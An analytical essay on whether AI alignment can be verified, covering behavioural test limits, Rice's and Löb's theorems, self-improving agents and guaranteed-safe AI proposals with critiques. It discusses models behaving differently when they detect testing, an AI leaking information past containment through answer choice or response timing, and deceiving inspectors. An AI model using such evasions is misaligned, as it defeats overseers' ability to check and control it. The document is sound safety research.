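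Interpretability may one day supply the missing definitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that its methods help people check and control models but do not directly address what a model should be aligned to. It also notes that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. For example, a network's answers might be explained equally well by its reporting what it believes or by its reporting what its users want to hear. A proof based on either explanation is no more certain than the explanation itself.

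### What tests cannot tell apart

Without a definition that applies to weights, people mostly judge a system by how it behaves in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that such evidence can't identify an aligned system. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on clues about whether somebody is testing it.
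3. There are two policies that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

No test restricted to those interactions can distinguish the two policies. The probability of any test record depends only on what the testers do and how the policy responds. Both policies respond in the same way throughout the test, so each possible record has the same probability under one policy as under the other.

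In one example, an agent crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges have them in deployment. An agent that always avoids the lava gets the same test results as one that takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from its third assumption, which is that the tests cannot separate the two policies. The first assumption is true of every real test, and the proof never uses the second. The proof applies just as well to a program with an ordinary bug on an untested input, so the result is close to Dijkstra's remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs.

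The theorem does not address how likely training is to produce a policy that only looks aligned, which is what matters in practice. Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt made it explicit that a test was under way and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that such models can exist, but not how likely they are to arise when nobody trains for that behavior.

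Tests are still useful under the theorem, because they provide evidence against every policy that would probably misbehave during them. But they can't change the relative odds of two policies that would give the same results. If only one of the two is aligned, someone who thought it ten times as likely as the other before the tests should think the same afterwards, however many tests there were. Any further confidence in the aligned policy must come from other evidence, such as the weights or knowledge of how training works.

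A second result in the paper is more informative. Let V be the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of action. Let I be the amount of information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that everything the system observes gives about which of the two it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If a system's observations carry no information about whether it is being tested, I is 0 and the system must behave the same way in tests and in real use. Testers can lower I by making tests more realistic, but it must be very small to limit the risk of rare disasters. With I at 0.005, an action that never occurs in tests could still occur 10% of the time in use. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require the system's observations to carry less than a trillionth of a bit about whether it is being tested.

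Both results concern people who can see only behaviour. Someone who has the weights could distinguish two policies that respond differently to even one untested input, using a proof that covers every input. To write that proof, they would first have to state the property that one policy has and the other lacks.

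## What logic rules out: Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for almost any property of what programs do, no general procedure can always report correctly whether a program has it. This applies to AI systems even when somebody has defined the property exactly and has all of a system's code and weights. Rice's theorem rules out much less, however, than several recent papers claim when they conclude that nobody can verify alignment. The fifth condition, that a guarantee stays true as the system changes, is limited by a different theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove about a successor that relies on the same proof system.

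### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on whether programs halt, or eventually stop. If a program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input, a programmer could write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G is run on its own text, it loops forever if D's answer is that G halts, and it stops if D's answer is that G doesn't halt. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

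Rice extended this to every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is never deleting a file. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of the program's text and can be checked by counting.

For safety the proof is short. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, takes the example of a program that must never open a safe, and uses a construction from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program:

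1. Run M on w, without letting it affect anything outside.
2. If M stops, open the safe.

The new program opens the safe exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is safe could therefore decide whether any given M halts on any given w, which is impossible.

If a program opens the safe, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no amount of running can show that a program never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody had settled the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote, though there are no counterexamples below 4 × 10^18. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is safe would have to settle it.

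Pérez-Acle considers two other rules: a program's output must not reveal a secret, and the program must eventually answer every request. Finite evidence can't confirm every violation of these rules either. For example, a request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered the next day, so the delay doesn't prove that the program broke the second rule.

### What a verifier can still do

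Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must give the right verdict on every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the binary search, or about a whole class of programs designed to be easy to verify. It also allows a verifier that is sound but incomplete, which certifies the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Linux has a verifier like this for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its kernel. If it rejects a harmless extension, the programmer rewrites it in a form the verifier accepts.

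A verifier that rejects programs it can't analyse also protects against hostile programmers. If someone makes a harmful action depend on the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, a sound verifier will not certify the program.

How many safe programs such a verifier fails to approve depends on which programs people write. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe, with no errors. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, running each program for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe one. Random programs seldom delay their harmful actions, but a hostile programmer can delay one for as long as they like, so short test runs are much weaker evidence about a program that might come from an adversary.

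### Machines that always stop

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The paper counts as an alignment property any set of input-output behaviours that includes some behaviours and excludes others. This definition covers even "prints an even number", so the central theorem restates Rice's theorem without adding anything specific to alignment. The theorem is true, but "completely" means that the verifier must certify every safe system, which engineers don't need.

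*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same theorem. The paper assumes a judge program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. No procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs, but an ordinary neural network with a fixed input size always finishes its calculation. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and have the judge check each output.

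Checking every possible input is infeasible in practice, because even a network that classifies small photographs has far too many. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. This approach requires no proof about the network, but it depends entirely on the judge, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

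Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, points out that the guarantee can fail when a network runs in a loop, as AI agents do. The loop may never end, and a judge of single outputs doesn't assess their combined effect. The researchers propose a counter that forces the agent to stop. They also note that a system guaranteed to stop can still be misaligned, even though its alignment is decidable.

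Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it holds in all finite structures, so none can decide in general whether a system is safe on every finite machine. But particular statements of this kind can be proved. The binary search proof, for example, covers sorted arrays of every finite length. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, though the calculation may take far too long.

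Pérez-Acle shows how long checking a program can take. If a program may run for only T steps, running it for T steps shows whether it opens the safe. A checker that is always right cannot do much better in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, which makes any verdict that arrives before the time limit wrong. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that simulated the whole run judged its program correctly. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or refuse to answer. The alternative is to run the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action, which works if people can recognise the action when it happens.

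### How many systems are safe

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the strongest claims of these papers. It argues that safe AI systems are almost impossible to find and impractical to check. Yao defines a system as perfectly safe if it does no harm on any input.

Yao proves that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The proof takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and builds a system that does harm on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The system is safe only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast general way to check that. The result is correct, and it is consistent with the difficulty verifiers have with large neural networks.

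Yao then extends the result to systems allowed a small error rate, if that rate is below 2^−m, and concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion is unachievable for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^−m gets smaller as systems get more complex. The theorem applies to a tolerance of one in a billion only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits.

Another of Yao's theorems is that networks with a safety margin of at least ε have zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so training would almost surely miss them. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push the margin below ε. That may be true if the margin is exactly ε. But if it is 2ε, all sufficiently small changes leave it above ε, because the margin varies continuously with the weights, as Yao states in the proof. The nearby networks are then safe too,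 and together they have positive volume.

Yao also calculates that only one in 65,536 behaviours is safe for a system with four-bit inputs and a yes-or-no output, and that the share shrinks extremely fast as inputs get longer. The calculation assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. If "yes" is harmful for only one of the 16 inputs, half of all behaviours are safe. The share of safe systems among all possible ones is also weak evidence about what engineers can build, since programmers can write a correct binary search even though almost no random string of characters is one.

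### A program that runs its own verifier

For any sound verifier, Pérez-Acle can write a safe program, q, that the verifier will never certify. q searches for the verifier's certificate that q is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the verifier certified q, q would open the safe and the certificate would be false. A sound verifier never issues false certificates, so the search never succeeds and q never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple verifiers, and each time it was only about 940 characters longer than the verifier.

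In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar program to argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and general at once. In their terms, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is general if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

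Their program runs the AI system to check whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this short proof, but the system itself can never correctly answer yes. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities only have to be right to within 0.25.

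The theorem is correct, but under its definitions, failing a single puzzle about itself disqualifies a system from being an AGI. People have similar blind spots, since nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no?" A second AI system that trusted the first could solve the puzzle as easily as a person can, and a system that answers "don't know" does no harm. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that looser ones may be enough in practice.

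### Whether every safe system has a proof

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, has argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. He cites Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies those axioms.

The program q is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier searches for proofs of safety from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. If there were a proof that q is safe, q would find it and open the safe. Each step of that run can be proved from the axioms, so they would also prove that q opens the safe, and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if the axioms are consistent, q is safe but they cannot prove it.

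This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem. Since there is no proof, there must be a model of the axioms in which q does open the safe. That model contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and q's search succeeds after one of these extra numbers of steps, which no real computer ever reaches. The theorem guarantees a proof only of what is true in every model, including strange ones like this, while people care about what the actual program does.

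Gumbau Mezquita explains why engineers can't rescue the claim by trying to rule out the strange models. First-order logic, which the completeness theorem is about, cannot exclude their extra numbers. Second-order logic can, but it has no complete set of proof rules.

Omohundro's claim also fails in more ordinary cases. Java's old binary search fails only on arrays of about a billion entries or more, so it is safe on a device with half a gigabyte of memory. Nobody can prove this from axioms that don't mention the device's memory, because those axioms also hold for larger devices, where the search can fail. Adding the memory limit to the axioms makes a proof possible, but someone first has to know that the limit matters.

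The claim does hold for a fully specified system that runs for a fixed number of steps on inputs of a fixed size, because a list of everything the system could do is then a proof, though usually one far too long to write out. Omohundro also advises designing systems so that proofs about them are easy to find, which is good advice whether or not every safe system has a proof.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

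Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. For certain rules that turn each version of a system into the next, no procedure can decide for every version whether the next one will have the same status, safe or unsafe. As stated, this result applies only if a program that never answers counts as unsafe, so it doesn't cover a ban such as never opening a safe, but almost the same proof works for bans.

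From this he concludes that even someone who knows that the current version is safe cannot decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and the paper's example contradicts it. In that example a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and Φ produces a program that answers at most one input. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can therefore tell that the next one won't be, and the undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

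The same conclusion holds for other rules. Suppose a harmless program prints the text of some program M, and the next version runs M and then opens the safe. Predicting whether the next version will open the safe then means deciding whether M halts. But a cautious system could decline to make such a change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes as having a "proof-carrying gate", rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change is worthwhile.

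Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AI with another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and is therefore just as hard to verify. Proof checkers are an exception, since Lean's kernel, a small, fixed program, can check proofs about systems far more capable than itself as long as it doesn't have to find the proofs.

Rice's theorem therefore doesn't stop a system from improving itself safely. A harder problem arises when the new version will also act on proofs, because the proof that it is safe must then cover anything it does on the basis of its own proofs.

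### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that can handle basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". T can express this statement itself, since a proof is a finite text that people can encode as a number. Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. People who rely on T believe this for every φ. Christiano and colleagues explain that T can prove it only for statements it already proves.

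Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

The proof uses three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T can prove that whenever it proves both A → B and A, it proves B. And T can prove □A → □□A. The proof also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, which T can prove equivalent to

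□ψ → φ

or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. Since ψ amounts to □ψ → φ, T then proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ and therefore also proves □ψ.
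4. From □ψ and step 2, T proves φ.

### An agent that has to approve its successor

Consider a robot that takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Its designers offer to replace it with a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Accepting the successor is an action, so the robot first needs a proof in T that everything the successor does will be safe.

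Let b be an action that the successor might take. The robot knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor takes b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, it needs

□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved this conditional for every action, it would prove every action safe, including releasing poison gas. The robot cannot avoid this problem by showing that the successor will never find a proof that releasing the gas is safe, because if T is consistent, there is no statement that T can prove to be unprovable in T.

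The robot could still approve a successor if it can check each of the successor's actions in advance, but a successor is useful mainly for doing things its predecessor couldn't work out. The robot cannot in general use this route to approve even an exact copy of itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and called it the Löbian obstacle. According to the paper's announcement, workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped refine the work. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which can do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

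Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only search for proofs up to a certain length, and uses it to show that two programs can cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would cause them to do so, so "if T proves it, it is true" is easy to establish, and the proof then follows from Löb's theorem. The theorem doesn't help with a successor's actions, because a proof that releasing gas is safe doesn't cause the gas to be safe.

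### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because T₁₀ includes the axiom that whatever T₉ proves is true. After ten replacements, the agent uses T₀, and the series has no weaker system for its successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that each agent in the chain must have a weaker theory than the one before.

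The first few steps down matter little in practice. Lean's logic is strong enough to prove that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, and proofs about software rarely need anything close to the full strength of those axioms. But no agent in such a chain can approve a successor with a stronger logic than its own, so people have to choose the chain's strongest logic at the start.

Designers can also restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only to prove theorems, or limiting which parts of its own code an agent may rewrite. If the original agent checks every proof before acting, it doesn't need to trust the successor. However, the first restriction requires the original agent to approve every action, which may be too slow, and the second prevents the protected parts of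 the code from improving.

Another approach is to stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. But small risks add up. If each replacement has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that a million replacements in a row all go right is only 37%.

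Christiano and colleagues think their heuristic estimates might support self-trust too. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, has infinitely many axioms. It can prove that any finite set of them is consistent, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that all of them together are. A heuristic estimator could treat the finite results as evidence that the whole system is consistent, and drop that conclusion if a contradiction turned up. It could also raise its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing it. People trust competent colleagues in a similar way, and both kinds of trust can be mistaken.

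The most developed theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to the claim that its axioms will not lead to a contradiction within any number of steps that a program can compute, and it comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for real problems.

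The remaining proposals weaken either the logic or the guarantee. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic must give up something that Löb's proof uses, such as one of the three conditions or the self-referential sentence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so someone has to renew the guarantee when that period ends.

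### Systems that do not act on proofs

Some people think the obstacle matters little for the AI systems that companies build. A trained neural network doesn't look for a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from helping to build its successor. Companies choose their next model using tests and engineers' judgement. Mathematicians also use set theory every day without trouble, even though they have no proof from its own axioms that it is consistent.

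This is right about what the theorem blocks. The Löbian obstacle prevents a certain kind of agent from proving that its successors are safe, but it doesn't make them dangerous. Still, a company that relies on tests has no proof of safety. A theorem about this year's model does not cover next year's, which has different weights, and tests of the new model don't establish what it will do in untested situations.

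People can avoid much of the difficulty by requiring a new proof for each version of the AI, with a specification and a proof checker that the AI cannot alter. Whether a new version meets the specification is then an ordinary mathematical question. Löb's theorem would matter again only if the answer depended on trusting proofs that the new version will find later, and people could then use a stronger logic to justify that trust. They would still have to accept the stronger logic without proving within it that it is sound, as mathematicians do now.

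They would also have to wait for each proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a new version starts acting before the verifier has finished, an uncertified system is at work in the meantime. A company whose competitors release new models every few months would have a strong reason not to wait.

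## Claims of provable safety for AI in the physical world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety rules. Drones, chip factories and biological laboratories would likewise carry out only actions with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is probably the only way to be sure of controlling an AI that is more intelligent than people.

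### The case for requiring proofs

The argument for provable safety starts from mathematical limits that apply to every intelligence. A very capable AI might bribe a guard, deceive an inspector or find a network weakness that no person would notice, but it can't prove a false theorem or do what is mathematically impossible. A proof therefore still holds as AI becomes more capable, whereas next year's model may be able to cheat on a test that this year's can't.

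People can also use proofs from an AI they don't trust. Finding a proof may require an enormous search, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little computation. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, can be written in about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let the AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

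Proponents of provable safety expected AI to take over the search for proofs. In 2020 a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath test, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If each step of a 40-step proof offers two choices, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, possible proofs. An AI that correctly guesses the halfway point can look for two 20-step proofs, with about two million possibilities in total.

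Finally, engineers can choose what they try to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that large neural networks are too messy inside to verify easily. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite what the networks learned as ordinary code with a proof attached. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that a finished network has no advantage over other programs that do the same calculation.

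Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the computer would not run the design program, the DNA synthesiser would not process the order and the drones would not fly. None of these defences requires the AI to have good intentions.

The argument about impossibility is correct, but a theorem only shows that something is impossible in a model. Fetzer and Cantwell Smith raised this problem in the 1980s. A newer example is an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until bits flip in the neighbouring rows. In the usual model of a computer, reading memory doesn't change its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge such gaps, and their list of open problems includes bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation.

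They are too optimistic about specifications, though. They write that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a system could meet that specification and still let the attacker in.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a smaller danger than models leaving out effects that involve no new physics, as happened with Rowhammer and Meltdown.

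### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, presented a broader and more cautious plan. The plan rests on an analogy with other dangerous technologies. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade. Aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to meet strict safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to meet similarly strict standards.

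A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes what may happen after each action in each situation.
- The safety specification gives the AI's policy a score between 0 and 1 in that world model. The score could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The verifier calculates the score, or proves a bound on it.

If the specification concerns some defined harm, the guarantee can take the form

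Pr(harm) ≤ δ, for every probability distribution the world model allows

The model may allow many distributions because its builders often don't know the exact probabilities. If they know only that a valve fails between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 uses, the verifier has to assume it fails once in 1,000. A proof that harm never happens is the special case in which δ is 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it:

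| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
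| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automatic search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier hasn't covered every case, but it shows how much is left to cover. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, for instance by using a very exact model of a sensor and a looser model of the people nearby.

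The AI can remain a black box because it doesn't act on the world directly. The verifier checks each output and blocks any that it can't show to be safe. Such a guarantee therefore doesn't imply that the AI is aligned. An AI that aimed to poison a city's water could run under a valid certificate, as long as the verifier stopped every attempt.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, describes the plan in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as a way to contain AI systems of roughly human-level ability and still get useful work from them. The plan doesn't try to change their goals, and she doesn't expect it to contain a system that can discover and exploit new physics by reasoning alone.

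A contained AI might still pass hidden information out through its answers. If a problem has 1,024 correct solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader of her post pointed out that the AI could also send information through its response time. The one-bit theorem would still be true, but only of a model that leaves out timing. The seL4 proof that secrets do not leak has a similar limit.

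### Predicting less in order to be right

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for a proof. Ammann replies that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45, and that upper limit may be enough for the proof.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second. Nobody can predict where pedestrians will go, so the world model allows them to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. While the robot brakes, it covers at most 1 metre and a pedestrian at most 3, so the gap closes by at most 4 metres. If the robot brakes whenever somebody is within 5 metres, it will always have stopped before anyone touches it. The proof covers every path a pedestrian could take, without modelling their intentions.

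The proof fails if somebody sprints at 7 metres per second, or steps out of a doorway 2 metres away. A more cautious model could allow for both, but then the robot would have to stop near every doorway. Even under the original model, the robot would never move in a crowded street. Engineers face this trade-off wherever they use the method. A model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to include what really happens, but fewer of the system's actions will pass verification.

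Two other techniques make such guarantees easier to obtain. One uses a runtime monitor, which compares the world with the model while the system is running and switches to a backup if they differ. The other pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier checks only that the cautious controller could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, so it doesn't have to analyze the capable controller's plan.

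Both devices need a safe state to return to. The delivery robot can stand still, but as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a self-driving car can't simply switch off in traffic. A backup controller also can't undo some actions, such as a laboratory mailing a dangerous sample or a chatbot revealing a secret.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument that adequate models of the world are possible. In the most frightening scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans, for which it would need an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if AI can be that dangerous, such models must be possible. But an attacker needs to be right about only one plan that works, so its model may not cover every way of doing harm, as a verifier's must. The AI's own model might also be as hard for people to read as the rest of its network.

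Proponents of provable safety have a stronger argument when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model. Regulators can then debate the assumptions, and engineers can monitor some of them, which they can't do with an assumption nobody has noticed.

### What the proof about a Mars lander covered

Andrew Dickson raised five objections to both plans in a 2024 essay, which Ammann considers one of the two most substantive critiques. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. A faulty transistor could have stopped the software, and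 correct software could not have saved a lander with a torn parachute.

According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes some 20% of the risk to software. If a mission has a 50% chance of failure and a proof removes all of the software's share, the chance falls to 40%. The proof would be well worth having, but it would not guarantee the mission's success.

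Dickson also thinks the advocates want to prove that complex systems in the physical world have a failure rate of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the 2024 plan, whose goal is a bound on the probability of failure. But Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

Dickson answered that only bounds very close to zero would be interesting for the worst threats. A DNA synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time is no use to anyone. It also matters what the probability refers to. If 1% of randomly chosen orders get past a filter, an attacker who finds one of them can use it every time. To protect people from attackers, a bound has to hold for any order an attacker chooses, and the world model has to describe what attackers can do.

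He also suspected that even a 50% guarantee would need nearly as detailed a model as a 100% one. The delivery robot is a counterexample, since a very crude model of pedestrians gives certainty as long as its assumptions hold. This works because distance and speed determine whether there is a collision, whereas no similarly simple quantity determines whether a piece of advice will hurt somebody.

A world model can also be wrong about whether the AI's surroundings are real. Suppose engineers prove that an AI can't harm anyone during a test, assuming the test runs in a sealed simulation. If a misconfiguration has connected the simulation to the internet, the theorem doesn't apply.

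### Complex threats and missing measurements

Dickson's second objection is that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. He argues that researchers could predict how a new virus would affect a person only by simulating the virus and the whole body for years of simulated time. In 2022 a leading group simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

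He adds that a perfect simulation would still need data on the starting state of everything in it. By 2024 researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes, and the mapping software still makes mistakes that people have to correct.

Ammann answers both points by arguing that safety proofs don't need exact forecasts. The delivery robot's verifier can work without data on where each pedestrian is heading, let alone the state of their brains, but it still needs confirmation that nobody is already standing within 5 metres behind a parked van. Looser models therefore greatly reduce the problem of missing measurements but don't remove it.

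Ammann also concedes part of Dickson's objection. He had asked how anyone could model whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, when the reader might post it online, put it in a speech or ignore it. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots at all, because natural language is too open. She doesn't think it suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do, either. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other fields with a solid scientific basis.

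### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesiser matches a design that has been proved safe. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a deliberate back door, and the buyer can't take apart every chip. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. He concludes that guarantees about physical machines would need continual inspections, which companies would resist and which could create security risks.

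Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that shows why inspection is hard. Someone at the factory adds one tiny capacitor to a chip. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, and once full, it opens a back door. The published design is correct, and the chip passes ordinary tests because they don't run that instruction often enough to fill the capacitor.

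Ammann proposes that machines use cryptography to show which certificate belongs to them, and that they carry hardware that reveals tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want such hardware to erase its secret keys if anyone opens it. These measures would make it much harder to swap or alter a machine after it leaves the factory. But a digital signature shows only that the machine holds a certain key. If the factory put the key into a chip with the extra capacitor, the signature would still be valid. Ammann accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware.

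In practice a buyer would combine the proof with other evidence, such as expert judgement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Reviewers of the proof would ask whether the verified model matches the system as built.

### Two theorems about a DNA synthesiser

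Both sides return to the DNA synthesiser. Much of their disagreement arises because one side has in mind a theorem that the machine never makes a sequence on a list, while the other has in mind a theorem that it never makes anything harmful.

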